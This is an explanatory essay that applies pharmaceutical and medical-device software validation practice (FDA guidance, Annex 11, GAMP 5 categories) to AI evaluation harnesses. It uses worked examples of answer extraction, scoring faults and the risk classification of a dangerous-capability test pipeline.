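# Computerized system validation as a model for trusting AI evaluation harnesses

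## What an evaluation harness does and what software validation requires

Makers of drugs and medical devices use computerized system validation (CSV) to show, with documented evidence, that a computer system does what its intended use requires. They keep that evidence current for as long as they use the system. CSV covers software that runs production equipment, calculates laboratory results or keeps the records that inspectors read, because a fault in any of these can let a bad product reach patients.

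An evaluation harness is software that sends test items to an AI model, collects the outputs, scores them and reports a result. A benchmark consists of the test items, their reference answers and a scoring rule, and the same benchmark can run in several harnesses.

People now act on harness scores. AI companies announce new models with benchmark scores, buyers use them to compare products, and several developers have published safety policies that use capability test results to help decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A drug company that releases a batch because a computer calculated a passing result has to show that the computer calculates correctly. AI companies have no settled duty to show the same of their harnesses when they publish a score or use one to conclude that a model is safe to release, even though harness bugs, parsing rules and prompt formats have moved reported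 scores by tens of percentage points.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses as engineering products in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*. They found that earlier research mostly concerned what to measure and took the measuring software for granted. They also say that faults stay hidden because a harness usually produces an average, whereas an ordinary software test passes or fails. A defect may therefore shift the score a little without raising an error.

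### One question through a harness

A medical benchmark might contain the question "Which organ produces insulin?", with the options liver, pancreas, spleen and kidney, and a stored reference answer of B. This example is invented, but most harnesses would handle it in roughly the same way. Zhao and colleagues divide the work into five stages: provisioning (installing the program and giving it access to a model), specification, execution, assessment and reporting. The harness loads the question during specification, along with the rest of the data, the model and the scorer, which will mark outputs right or wrong.

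The benchmark stores the item as data: a question, four options and the position of the correct one. A prompt template, which is fixed text with gaps for this data, turns the item into a prompt. Whoever writes the template decides whether the options carry letters or numbers, whether a few solved questions come before the real one, and whether the prompt instructs the model to reply with a single letter. Leaving out the solved questions can change the score, because a model that has just read five answers in the form "Answer: C" is more likely to reply in a form the rest of the program can read.

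The harness then calls the model, either on local hardware or through the model company's online interface, and passes along settings such as the maximum length of the reply. That limit matters a great deal for models that reason at length before they answer. If the limit is 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the model needs 1,500 to get to "B", the reply breaks off and the harness has nothing to score. Some harnesses compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D instead of asking for a written reply, and this can give the same model a different score.

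Answer extraction is the step that picks the final answer out of a reply, often with a search pattern. Suppose the complete reply is, "A common mistake is to choose the liver. The correct answer is B." A pattern that takes the first capital letter from A to D standing alone returns A, because the reply opens with the word "A". A pattern that takes the last such letter returns B here, but given "The answer is B, not A" it returns A. Both patterns look reasonable, but each marks some correct replies as wrong.

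The scorer compares the extracted letter with the reference and records 1 or 0. Its designer has to decide how to score a reply when extraction finds no letter. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 items right and 250 wrong, and the program cannot read the other 50 replies, then accuracy is 70.0% when the unreadable replies count as wrong and 73.7% when they are dropped.

Aggregation combines the score for each question, one or zero, into a headline figure that depends on how the questions are weighted. Suppose a benchmark has 100 anatomy questions and 1,000 law questions, and a model gets 90% of the anatomy questions and 60% of the law questions right. Its score is 62.7% if every question counts equally and 75% if every subject does. Both figures are correct, but they are not comparable with each other.

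The harness's last step is to report the results. A score of 70% on 1,000 items has a sampling error of nearly three points either way at the 95% confidence level, so a rival model's score of 72% may not reflect a real difference. Readers can see this only if the harness reports the error. Of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined, 13 can quantify uncertainty, and only 5 can raise an alert when a score drops between runs.

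To study what goes wrong in practice, the same researchers collected 19,638 problem reports, feature requests and questions from the harnesses' public code repositories. They kept the 16,560 that concerned running an evaluation and sorted them by stage and cause, using a language model calibrated against human labels. The specification stage accounts for 41.4% of them, largely because harnesses depend on outside models and datasets that change or become unavailable. Code that runs but returns incorrect results accounts for 8.3% overall and 25.9% in the assessment stage, which includes scoring and aggregation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main engineering burden is getting harnesses to run at all. That seems right about developers' time, but the reports are weaker evidence about wrong scores, because users notice and report crashes, while a misread answer produces a plausible number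 that nobody has reason to report.

### The terms of validation, in a laboratory spreadsheet

The vocabulary of validation is easier to learn from something smaller than a harness, such as a spreadsheet in a drug laboratory. A chemist measures the active ingredient in three samples from a batch of tablets and enters each result as a percentage of the dose on the label. According to its specification, the spreadsheet averages the three numbers and displays PASS if the average is between 95.0 and 105.0, and FAIL otherwise.

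Its intended use is the job people rely on it to do, in this case telling the laboratory whether the batch meets its limits. The same software can have several intended uses, and the amount of proof needed differs between them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). A device maker that uses a commercial spreadsheet only to record time and temperature readings from a curing process may need little beyond an assessment of the vendor and a correct installation. If the maker adds a custom formula that calculates statistics from those readings to judge whether the process is performing suitably, further validation may be necessary because the intended use has changed, even though the commercial product has not.

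Verification means checking that software meets its specification. For the tablet spreadsheet, a tester would enter 96, 98 and 100 and expect an average of 98.0 and a PASS, then try measurements that average 94.9 and 95.0 to check the pass boundary. A careful tester would also leave one cell empty, because common spreadsheet functions skip empty cells when they average, so a forgotten third measurement can still produce a PASS. The harness designer had to make the same choice about whether to leave out unreadable replies. The FDA's 2002 guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* also counts code inspections, document reviews and other analyses as verification.

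Validation goes further. In that guidance, the FDA defines it as confirmation, by examination and objective evidence, that the specifications match "user needs and intended uses" and that the software consistently fulfils its requirements. The difference matters when the specification itself is wrong. Suppose the laboratory's written procedure requires every sample to fall between 95.0 and 105.0, but the spreadsheet's specification checks only the average. If the chemist enters 93, 97 and 98, the average is 96.0 and the spreadsheet displays PASS. Verification finds no fault because the spreadsheet meets its specification, but validation does because the laboratory needed to know about the sample at 93.

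A validated spreadsheet stays validated only while someone controls changes to it. If a colleague inserts a row for a fourth sample and the formula still covers three, the earlier evidence no longer applies to the file in use. Validation therefore requires change control, in which people record and assess each change, and retest where necessary, before it takes effect.

The evidence can be short. The FDA's sample record for a spreadsheet that graphs data on defective products fits on a page. It contains the intended use, the reasoning about risk, the version (1.2), the functions that the tester tried, and one deviation. The user typed text into a field meant for numbers, and the row showed an error. The maker restricted the field to numbers and repeated the test. The record ends with a conclusion, a name and a date.

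These terms apply to the insulin question. A programmer can verify that an extraction pattern returns the first capital letter standing alone, as specified, but the harness will still misread a correct reply. Intended use also helps settle the argument over whether a model that answers "the pancreas" when the prompt asked for a letter should get the point. It should if the score is meant to show medical knowledge, but not if the harness is meant to test whether a model follows format instructions. Without a written intended use, neither side can show that the other's scorer is defective.

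Measurement validity is whether a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a separate engineering problem from the reliability of the harness, because a sound metric gives unreliable results in fragile software, and sound software can run a poor benchmark flawlessly. Drug laboratories similarly validate the chemical method that measures the ingredient separately from the spreadsheet that does the arithmetic, and success in one is little evidence of success in the other.

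### Where the duty to validate comes from

In the United States, the duty is set out in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations and differs by product. The oldest provision, from 1978, covers drugs and appears in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the code, as *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*. Drug makers who use computers in manufacturing must check them routinely under a written program. They must also check input and output data and formulas for accuracy, and how often they do so depends on the system's complexity and reliability. Another requirement closely fits the tablet spreadsheet. If a computer takes over calculations connected with laboratory analysis and the firm therefore no longer keeps the usual backup data, the firm must keep a written record of the program "along with appropriate validation data".

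Part 11 of the same title, which took effect in August 1997, covers electronic records and signatures in every field the FDA regulates. Its validation clause, in the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, requires firms to validate systems that hold electronic records, so that the systems are accurate and reliable, perform consistently as intended and make it possible to "discern invalid or altered records". In a closed system, the people responsible for the records control who has access.

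Read alone, the clause suggests stricter enforcement than the FDA practices. Industry complained that broad readings of Part 11 raised costs and discouraged new technology. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), the agency announced enforcement discretion, meaning that it did not intend to act against firms over the Part 11 requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying, subject to the conditions in the guidance. The clause stayed in force, as did the underlying rules for each product, which the FDA calls predicate rules and which include Section 211.68. The agency advised firms to base the extent of validation on a documented risk assessment, and said that validation would not be important for a word processor used only to write procedures. In 2003 it expected to revise Part 11 soon, but the validation clause remains in 2026. The FDA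 still describes the discretion as its policy, though it expressly excludes software for device production or device quality systems.

Device makers work under Part 820, which used to contain its own software validation clause, § 820.70(i). The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) removed most of the old text and incorporated by reference ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality management systems, effective 2 February 2026. The eCFR's *§ 820.10 Requirements for a quality management system* now requires a manufacturer to document a system that complies with the standard, and three of the standard's subclauses deal with validating software. Subclause 4.1.6 covers software used in the quality management system, 7.5.6 covers software used in production, and 7.6 covers software used for monitoring and measurement. The effort must be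 proportionate to the risk of using the software. The FDA regards the new requirements, taken together, as substantially similar to the old ones, so a device maker's duty to validate software has changed little.

Subclause 7.6 is the most relevant of the three to evaluation harnesses because it covers software that checks whether something meets a requirement.

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines, states that "The application should be validated; IT infrastructure should be qualified." Manufacturers should be able to justify their test protocols and acceptance criteria from a risk assessment, and they should test data limits and error handling, which would reveal the empty spreadsheet cell. They should change systems only under a defined procedure and evaluate them periodically to confirm that they remain valid.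 They should also assess and document the adequacy of automated testing tools. A harness is an automated testing tool, and few AI developers publish such an assessment for theirs.

The annex is formally guidance on interpreting the GMP principles in EU directives, and its 2011 text is still current. A draft revision with stricter requirements on system life cycles, suppliers and audit trails was open for comment from July to October 2025, according to *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) from PIC/S, a cooperation scheme among medicines inspectorates. The draft drew about 2,900 comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported in April that detailed review of the comments had not yet begun, and PIC/S news published up to 12 November 2026 includes no adoption.

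### The status of GAMP 5 and the FDA's assurance guidance

People who validate systems spend much of their time with two documents that are not law. One is GAMP 5, a guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, which published the second edition in 2022. It describes how to specify, test and maintain a system over its life, and how to scale the work to risk, complexity and novelty, partly by sorting software into categories. Wyn and Clark (2023), in *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition*, call it by far the leading international guidance on the subject. Their article appeared in ISPE's own magazine, so the praise deserves some discount, but the FDA also lists the second edition in a footnote as one resource that manufacturers may consult, as it listed GAMP 4 in 2003. A firm can depart from GAMP 5 without breaking any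 rule, but it must still meet the regulations some other way.

The other document is the FDA's guidance on Computer Software Assurance (CSA), a risk-based approach in which the effort spent on validation increases with the harm a software failure could do. The FDA issued a draft in September 2022 and the final version, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, on 24 September 2025. On 3 February 2026, one day after the new Part 820 took effect, the agency superseded both with the current text, which cites the ISO 13485 subclauses and has "Quality Management System" in its title.

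The current guidance is final but not binding. The FDA uses "should" to mark a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The obligation to validate comes from Part 820 and ISO 13485, and the guidance describes one way of meeting it that the agency finds acceptable.

Its scope is also narrower than the attention it receives suggests. The FDA wrote it for software that device makers use in production or in their quality management systems, and it excludes software that is itself a medical device. The agency's drug centre was consulted on the text but did not issue it. Nothing in it is addressed to drug makers, so the laboratory with the tablet spreadsheet would have to follow § 211.68, Part 11 as far as the FDA enforces it and, if it tests medicines for the European market, Annex 11.

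## The FDA's Computer Software Assurance guidance

In its February 2026 CSA guidance, the FDA recommends four steps for any software that a device maker uses in production or quality management. The maker identifies what each part of the software is for, determines whether its failure could compromise safety, chooses tests in proportion to that risk, and keeps a record. In its 2002 guidance, the agency had already encouraged makers to scale their effort to risk. The newer guidance adds a specific criterion for high risk and accepts much shorter records.

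### Why the FDA moved away from document-heavy validation

Device makers had tended to validate everything in the same way. *FDA’s Draft Computer Software Assurance Guidance Changes the Game* (2022), by the law firm King & Spalding, traces the habit to two decades of guidance that called for one standard set of activities and documents. A spreadsheet for tracking defects needed the same kinds of documents as a planning system that cost millions of dollars. Davidson, in *Advancing the Transition to Computer Software Assurance*, describes the result as a "test-everything approach, laden with screenshots", which companies kept up because they feared inspectors would object to anything lighter. A tester following this approach can collect many screenshots of correct behavior without ever trying the input that breaks the software.

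Validation was expensive. *Stop Validating Computer Systems to Death!*, a 2018 column by the industry analyst Matlis, put its cost at 1 to 1.5 times the cost of implementing the software, and ISPE mentions reports of twice the cost of the basic system. A joint team from the FDA and industry estimated that a test that took 14 hours with a written script would take 2 hours without one. On that assumption, a $10 billion company with 100 systems would save $1.62 million a year, or $16,200 per system, which is not a large sum for such a company. These figures come from people who wanted the practice to change, so they are better evidence that people found validation too expensive than of its exact cost.

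A more serious charge was that the paperwork made devices worse. In 2011 the FDA launched its *Case for Quality*, a program that treats compliance as the minimum and looks for practices that improve quality. According to ISPE's summary, the agency argued in a report that year that too much attention to compliance can divert money and managers from quality to documentation. Manufacturers also put off automation that could have reduced errors, partly because they would have had to validate it. *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality* (Newberger, 2011) describes the report as drawing on interviews with quality experts, blinded interviews with companies, and databases of recalls and device problems. That is reasonable evidence of what people in the industry believed. The FDA also found that manufacturers who manage their main production risks often receive fewer complaints, but this does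 not show that shorter validation records would have the same effect.

Companies' fear of inspectors may have been exaggerated. According to King & Spalding, the share of FDA inspection observations that concerned this software requirement was in the low single digits for years. The share could be low because inspectors cared little about the requirement, or because companies documented so much that inspectors found little to cite.

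When the FDA announced the final text in September 2025, it gave two further reasons for the guidance: testing alone is often not enough to establish that software is fit for its intended use, and manufacturers wanted a more iterative approach because software changes quickly.

### Intended use, one feature at a time

A manufacturer first determines whether the software is part of production or the quality management system. Software that automates production, inspection or testing, or that maintains a quality record, is directly part of production or the quality system. Tools that test or monitor such software, and programs for general record-keeping, play a supporting role. Manufacturers must validate both kinds, but the FDA expects supporting software to carry less risk and need less work. Software for email, accounting and general networking usually falls outside the requirement.

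The maker asks this about each feature, function or operation, whereas older guidance mostly addressed whole systems. A company that buys a large planning system and uses a third of it can concentrate on that third. At an FDA webinar on the draft in October 2022, a participant asked whether companies had to validate Word or Excel used out of the box. Francisco Vicenty, who managed the Case for Quality program, replied that unconfigured software needed little more, but that a company with its own calculations in a spreadsheet validates "that specific sheet, that application, not Excel."

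### The test for high process risk

Process risk is the potential of a software failure to compromise production or the quality system. The FDA calls it high when a failure may cause a "quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety". The risk is not high if a failure would cause no quality problem, or if it would spoil a product but something else in the process should keep that product from hurting anyone.

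The maker has to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones. The FDA's example is a power outage, which may be improbable on any given day but is foreseeable over the years a system is in use.

Software generally poses a high process risk, according to the FDA, if it does any of the following:

- maintains conditions such as temperature or pressure that are essential to device safety
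- measures, inspects or analyzes a product or process, or determines whether it is acceptable, "with limited or no additional human awareness or review"
- corrects a process on the basis of monitoring data or automated feedback, again without further human review
- produces instructions or labeling that patients and users need to operate the device safely
- automates the tracking of data that the maker considers essential to safety and quality

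Software that collects data for people to review generally does not pose a high process risk, nor does software that logs complaints, routes corrective actions or automates an existing calculation. One program can fit more than one of the listed examples. A spreadsheet that averages three measurements automates an existing calculation, but if it also prints PASS and nobody looks at the measurements, it determines acceptability. The maker then has to go back to the definition of high process risk and ask what would happen if the PASS were wrong.

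The FDA uses two restocking examples to show how human review affects a feature's risk class. In both, a planning system automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line, and a fault could cause a quality problem by sending the wrong material. In the first factory, a qualified person checks all materials before use and should reject the wrong ones, so the manufacturer classes the feature as intermediate risk, which counts as not high. In the second, similar software also does the checking, and no one reviews the materials before use. The wrong material could then end up in a finished device, so the manufacturer classes the feature as high risk.

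This reasoning depends on how reliably the person checking catches mistakes. The FDA specifies a qualified person but gives no figure for how often that person must catch a mistake. The draft guidance also advised that other controls in the process can justify less assurance work. In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2022) warned that companies could take this as permission to neglect technical controls wherever a manual control also exists.

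The evidence a maker needs for a feature with high process risk depends on the medical device risk, meaning the potential harm to a patient or user, and is greatest where that harm could be severe. For other features, it depends on the risk to the process. King & Spalding thought the draft guidance was inconsistent because the FDA defined high process risk by any compromise of safety but elsewhere seemed to reserve it for severe harm. The final text is easier to apply if the reader keeps the two scales separate. A threat to safety puts a feature in the high class, and the severity of the potential harm then determines how much testing it gets.

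### Scripted and unscripted testing

In scripted testing, a person or program carries out test cases written beforehand. For the tablet spreadsheet in the previous section, a script might be to enter 96, 98 and 100 and check for an average of 98.0 and a PASS. In unscripted testing, the tester does not follow written test cases. The FDA describes several kinds of unscripted testing, using definitions from an international standard on software testing.

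Scenario testing runs through sequences of interactions between the software and other systems, including users. For example, a tester might act as a chemist who enters three results, corrects one and passes the sheet to a supervisor. In error guessing, the tester uses knowledge of past failures to choose tests, such as leaving a cell blank because spreadsheets skip empty cells. In exploratory testing, the tester designs each test based on the results of the last one, so if a number behaves oddly when pasted from another program, the tester tests more pasted numbers.

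The FDA suggests scripted testing, or a mix of scripted and unscripted testing, for high-risk features, and unscripted methods for the rest. This is not a rule, and the FDA notes that unscripted testing may sometimes suit a high-risk feature better.

One example in the guidance applies different levels of testing to functions of a single purchased system, which manages products that fail to meet requirements. If the function that opens a new case fails, it could cause a delay, but the device maker has other procedures for separating and labeling the affected products, so exploratory testing is enough. The maker uses scenario testing with users for the electronic signature function. Another function prompts staff to consider a correction or recall when a faulty product has already left the company. If the prompt fails, staff might not start a recall, so the maker writes a detailed test script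 that covers the ways the function could fail, and repeats the tests in various scenarios.

Unscripted testing still leaves a record. The amount of writing before and after the test depends on the method:

| Type of testing | Written before the test | Description kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted, robust | Objectives, step-by-step cases, expected results | Detailed report and a result for each case |
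| Scripted, limited | A limited set of cases with expected results, and a note of any unscripted testing | Summary and a result for each case |
| Scenario | No test plan | Summary of the features and functions tested |
| Error guessing | No test plan | Summary of the failure modes tested |
| Exploratory | Broad objectives with pass/fail criteria | Summary of the objectives tested |

At the FDA webinar, one participant objected that the device regulation then required validation "according to an established protocol", which seemed to rule out testing without a written plan. Vicenty replied that the phrase leaves a lot of flexibility and that unscripted testers still set objectives. The regulation has not contained that clause since February 2026, so the objection has lost its original basis. Another participant asked whether there was a minimum amount of assurance work and was told that the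 FDA had outlined none.

### What goes into the record

Whatever the method, the FDA recommends recording the intended use, the risk analysis result, a description of the testing, the issues found, a conclusion that the software is acceptable, and the tester's name with the date. A reviewer approves the record "when appropriate".

The guidance's sample record for a spreadsheet that graphs data on defective products shows how intended use and risk determine the testing. The maker uses the graphs only for monitoring, and separate controls and inspections keep defective products from leaving the factory. A wrong graph should therefore not compromise safety, so the maker chooses exploratory testing. The goal is to show that users can create, read, update and delete analyses. All four functions pass, though updating fails on the first attempt because of text typed into a numeric field.

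Jane Smith, the tester in the example, leaves the failure in the record, which has no second signature. The spreadsheet is still accepted because the error was immediately visible and did not affect the intended use, and because the test passed after the maker restricted the field.

A single name is enough because the risk is low. If the spreadsheet decided which products to ship, the maker would probably need a written protocol, a result for each test case and, under many companies' procedures, an authorized approver's signature. The FDA also encourages makers to keep system logs and other digital records instead of screenshots, which avoids much of the copying.

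### What commenters asked for

Many commenters on the 2022 draft liked the approach but disliked the vocabulary and the scope. *Industry seeks clarity, ICH Q9 alignment in FDA’s device production software guidance* (Craven, 2022) summarizes the main requests. Several commenters wanted the FDA to adopt the terms of ICH Q9, an international guideline on managing quality risks in medicines. The European Compliance Academy objected that a title about software alone might lead companies to neglect the process a computerized system controls, the written procedures and the staff, which validation also covers. The genetic testing company 23andMe asked the agency to confirm that unscripted testing fulfills the validation requirement, and does not merely "help to fulfill" it.

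The FDA granted none of these requests. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the agency kept its own definitions and did not align the text more closely with similar guidance. The title still includes "software assurance", and the current text still describes the approach as "helping to fulfill validation requirements". A cautious quality manager can read that phrase as a reason to keep the old documents as well.

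ISPE also asked the FDA to state publicly that its drug center and inspection staff would accept CSA methods. The final guidance contains no such statement, so a drug maker that uses CSA has to defend it from the general principles the agency already accepts.

The agency did make some of the changes commenters wanted. It added definitions of cloud services, more examples, advice on judging software vendors and a reference to its cybersecurity guidance. It also cites the 2022 edition of the testing standard, as ISPE had suggested. *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that manufacturers can apply the framework to AI tools used in production or the quality system.

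ISPE also asked the FDA to exempt the tools that companies use to develop and test other software, a request that bears directly on AI evaluation. GAMP 5 treats testing tools as infrastructure outside the regulated scope, and Annex 11 requires only a documented assessment of their adequacy. ISPE argued that requiring validation would discourage companies from using these tools and raise costs without making products safer. The FDA kept them among the supporting software that manufacturers must validate, but conceded that vendor records, installation or configuration may be enough.

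### Applying the test to an evaluation harness

An AI evaluation harness is a program for testing other software, so it could arguably be treated as one of these low-risk tools, and two of the FDA's examples support that reading. One is a tool that records what users do on screen and turns it into test scripts. The manufacturer classes it as low risk because it runs in a separate environment and a fault would only delay updates. The other simulates peak load on a cloud storage system. Its results go into the validation file, but the agency still recommends the least burdensome way of checking it because it does not alter the production code or add data to the production system; a harness similarly does not alter the model it tests.

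A scorer is more like inspection equipment, however, when a company applies a pass mark to its result. The load-testing tool supplies one measurement for a file that people then assess. A scorer may grade thousands of outputs and produce the one figure that decides whether a model passes, often without anyone reading the outputs. This looks much more like software that determines acceptability with little human review.

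The FDA's definition of high process risk does not fit evaluation harnesses, because it depends on harm to a patient or device user, and misreading a benchmark answer does not injure a patient. Applied literally, it would put almost every harness in the low-risk class, no matter how much depended on its score.

A workable substitute is to ask what decision the score informs and what would happen if the score were wrong. The FDA comes close to this in its example of a business analytics program. The manufacturer classifies the reporting functions as not high risk, partly because the software is "not intended to inform quality decisions". It classifies the functions that connect to its databases as high risk, because corrupted data could hide a quality trend that someone should have acted on. The reports draw on the same data, so the two classifications are consistent only if nobody uses the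 reports to make quality decisions.

The same harness, with the same scorer, could therefore belong in different risk classes depending on its use. If an engineer runs it every night to check whether a training run has gone wrong, a false alarm wastes a morning's work, and error guessing is probably enough testing. If the company publishes the score to attract customers, a fault could mislead buyers, which is a quality problem even when nobody is in danger. If the company uses a low score to conclude that the model cannot help with a dangerous task and so needs no extra safeguards, a fault could lead it to release the model without safeguards it needs. That use belongs in the high-risk class, and the harness should go through scripted tests with replies whose correct scores are known.

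A scorer that fails to recognize correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. That error is unsafe in a test of dangerous knowledge, but in a marketing comparison it mostly hurts the company marketing the model. A risk analysis for a harness should therefore state whether each foreseeable fault would raise or lower the score, and which direction is dangerous.

Human review lowers the risk in the restocking example because a person looks at the materials directly. It can do the same here, but only if the reviewer looks at the replies that were scored. A manager who signs off on a score of 41% can't tell from the score that it should have been 55%. Someone who compares a sample of the model's replies with the scorer's marks might notice the error, if the sample is large enough. If the scorer misreads 5% of replies, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 36% chance of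 finding no errors. Checking 60 reduces that chance to about 5%.

Classifying an AI evaluation harness by the decision it feeds is a weaker test than the FDA's in one respect. The FDA's test concerns injury to patients, which both the company and the inspector recognize as a harm, and the device maker has a legal duty to validate. An AI developer that classifies its own harness has an interest in understating the importance of the decision. Labeling the harness "for research only" would remove most of the validation work, even though a score it produced could appear in a release document a month later.

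A company can guard against this by recording, before the run, which decision the score will inform, and by repeating the risk analysis when anyone wants to use the score for a more consequential one. A device maker would do the same when adding a formula to a spreadsheet used as a log.

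## GAMP 5 categories applied to one AI evaluation pipeline

The decision a score informs determines how carefully a company should test its harness, but not where in the harness to look for faults. A harness runs on other people's software and often contains code that the company wrote for one test. ISPE's GAMP 5 sorts the parts of a computerized system into four categories, mainly by how much custom work each part required. A part that thousands of people use should have fewer undiscovered faults than a part with one user, so it should need less testing.

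### The four categories

Category 1 is the infrastructure that applications run on, meaning operating systems, databases, programming languages and network tools. A company records the software's version, confirms that it installed correctly and checks that it works. *Understanding and Interpreting the New GAMP 5 Software Categories* (McDowall, 2009) calls this qualifying the software, which takes less work than validating it.

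Category 3 covers non-configured products, which a company uses as supplied. Users can enter settings such as a default printer or a report title, but none that change how the software processes data. Category 4 covers configured products. The company uses the supplier's tools to change what the product does, for example by setting the order in which managers sign a record, without changing its code. Category 5 covers custom applications, which are written for one company's purpose.

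The category depends on how a company uses the software. McDowall helped validate one application that was category 3 when it ran a mass spectrometer (an instrument that identifies chemicals by mass) as installed, but category 4 when it ran another instrument and the laboratory had set up electronic signatures. A spreadsheet program is infrastructure, but the calculation a chemist builds in it is not, and a macro that automates the calculation is custom software.

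People argue about the border between categories 4 and 5. Suppliers know that custom code worries buyers, so they tend to say "configuration" even when the buyer has to write a script. Under GAMP 5, a script written in a product's internal language to meet a business requirement belongs in category 5.

Category 2 used to be firmware, the software stored on a chip inside an instrument. ISPE dropped the category in the first edition of GAMP 5, in 2008, because firmware had come to range from fixed instructions to programs that users write, and the other categories could cover all of it. McDowall advised laboratories to ignore the change for balances and pH meters, whose firmware users cannot alter. A chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, the American book of drug standards, called only for qualifying such instruments, and McDowall saw no benefit in validating them as well. Wakeham writes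 in *Critical Thinking, Not Categorization* that ISPE kept the remaining categories because many companies had built their validation policies on them.

### Expert judgement in the second edition

Those policies often became checklists. A company gave an entire system one category number and produced the documents listed for that number. In the preface to the second edition, ISPE warned that "prescriptive and rigid compliance-based approaches" may do little to manage the actual risk. *GAMP 5 update* (Wakeham, Vuolo-Schuessler and Ferrell, 2022) quotes this passage with approval. The edition adds an appendix on critical thinking, ISPE's term for the informed judgement of people who know both the software and the process it serves.

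The 2022 edition also renamed the categories; category 3, for example, became "standard system components". Most systems mix several categories, and ISPE wants companies to classify the components separately. Ashworth (2026), in *When Is a Category Not a Category?*, finds whole-system categories useful only in early, informal planning, such as deciding how closely to examine a supplier.

A component's category helps estimate how likely the component is to contain leftover defects. According to Ashworth, that likelihood depends on how complex the component was to create and how novel it is, both of which vary by degrees. A very complex configured component may be more likely to contain a defect than a very simple custom one. A product new to the market may need more testing than its category suggests, whereas an exact copy of a configuration that already works elsewhere may need only a check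 of its parameters.

GAMP 5 combines that likelihood with severity and detectability. Wakeham, who was secretary of GAMP's global steering committee but worked for a company that sells validation services, gives the example of a requirement that only authorized users can open a system holding laboratory results. The severity of a failure is high whatever the software's category, because it depends on the business process. If the access control is a standard function, the probability of failure may be low, which puts the requirement in risk class 2. If the control is configured or custom, the probability may be higher, which puts it in class 1. The final priority (high, medium or low) depends on the risk class and on how reliably someone would detect the failure.

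### A pipeline for a dangerous-capability test

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its new model could help attackers find security flaws in software. It uses a test with 300 tasks. In each task, the model gets a source code file with one planted flaw and has to name the faulty function and the type of flaw. If the model solves at least 50% of the tasks, company policy requires extra safeguards before release. The company and its numbers are invented.

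The test runs in a container, which packages an operating system with the programs the test needs, including Python libraries (collections of ready-made code). These are category 1. *GAMP® Considerations When Relying on Open-Source Software* (Canterbury and Druar, 2022) puts most open-source software in this category and specifically mentions libraries.

The inference server loads the model and answers requests from the harness. It is category 4 because the team sets the maximum length of a reply and the format in which the server presents a conversation to the model, and both can change what the model writes. Category 1, for infrastructure, could also be defended, since Agazzi and Menin report in *ISPE GAMP 5 Guidance Second Edition* that ISPE now includes tools that directly affect a regulated process in that category.

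The team uses an open-source harness exactly as released, so the harness is category 3. The task configuration file is category 4 and selects the tasks, the prompt template and the search pattern that extracts answers. The search pattern is a borderline case because it is a small program in its own language. If the team adds a Python function to the file, that function is category 5.

The team also wrote a scorer, which compares the function and flaw type in each reply with the reference and accepts different names for the same flaw. A notebook, which is a document that mixes code with its results, then averages the marks. Both are category 5, although the notebook has only a dozen lines of code.

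### When the score tracks training progress

The engineers first run the pipeline as a nightly check on the partly trained model. Severity is low because a wrong score does little harm in this use, and detection is fairly good because a sudden jump stands out against the scores from earlier nights.

| Part | Category | Foreseeable failure | Risk | Assurance activity | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
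| Container and libraries | 1 | A library update changes the results | Low | Fix every version and check that the container starts | Automatic list of versions |
| Inference server | 4 | Long replies break off before the answer | Low | Send a few prompts and read the replies | Settings file and a short note |
| Open-source harness | 3 | A default setting removes part of a long source file | Low | Install a stable release and run its own tests | Version and test log |
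| Task configuration file | 4 | The file selects the wrong prompt template | Low | Ask a colleague to read the file | Copy of the file with the reader's name |
| Custom scorer | 5 | Correct replies get a mark of 0 | Medium | Guess at awkward replies and try them | List of replies tried and faults found |
| Averaging notebook | 5 | Tasks that never ran count as wrong | Low | Recalculate one night's average by hand | Short note with name and date |

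The scorer has the highest risk in the table because it contains new code with many possible inputs. The notebook is in the same category, but it is less likely to contain an error because it is a dozen lines that calculate an average.

A constant fault does little damage in this use. If the scorer misses a tenth of the correct answers every night, the engineers can still see whether the model is improving. A change in the pipeline between nights is a bigger risk, because it could look like a problem with the training. Keeping every component at a fixed version is therefore probably more useful than testing any one of them at length.

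### When the score decides on safeguards

The company then runs the same pipeline on the finished model to determine whether it has crossed the 50% threshold. The parts, categories and foreseeable failures are unchanged, so the second table omits the category and failure columns.

| Part | Risk | Assurance activity | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container and libraries | Medium (was low) | No change | No change |
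| Inference server | High (was low) | Scripted test with replies close to the length limit, then a search of the final outputs for replies that broke off | Result of each case and the number of broken replies |
| Open-source harness | High (was low) | Review of every default that can affect the score, and a comparison of the prompts sent with the original files | List of defaults with reasons, and all 300 prompts |
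| Task configuration file | High (was low) | Formal review against the written intended use, and a scripted trial on tasks with known results | Approved file, review comments and trial results |
| Custom scorer | High (was medium) | Scripted test on 200 correct and 200 wrong replies, marked beforehand by two experts | Expected and actual mark for each reply, with every deviation |
| Averaging notebook | High (was low) | A second person calculates the score with separate code, including a case with missing tasks | Both programs and both results |

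All six risk ratings rise, and five of the six parts need more work. Severity is now high, as the FDA's risk test also suggests for a score used to decide on safeguards. Errors are also harder to detect, because the finished model gets a single final score, with none from the night before to compare it with. The categories inform only the estimate of probability, the one factor that the new use doesn't change. They therefore don't show that the harness, still an unmodified category 3 product, has gone from low risk to high.

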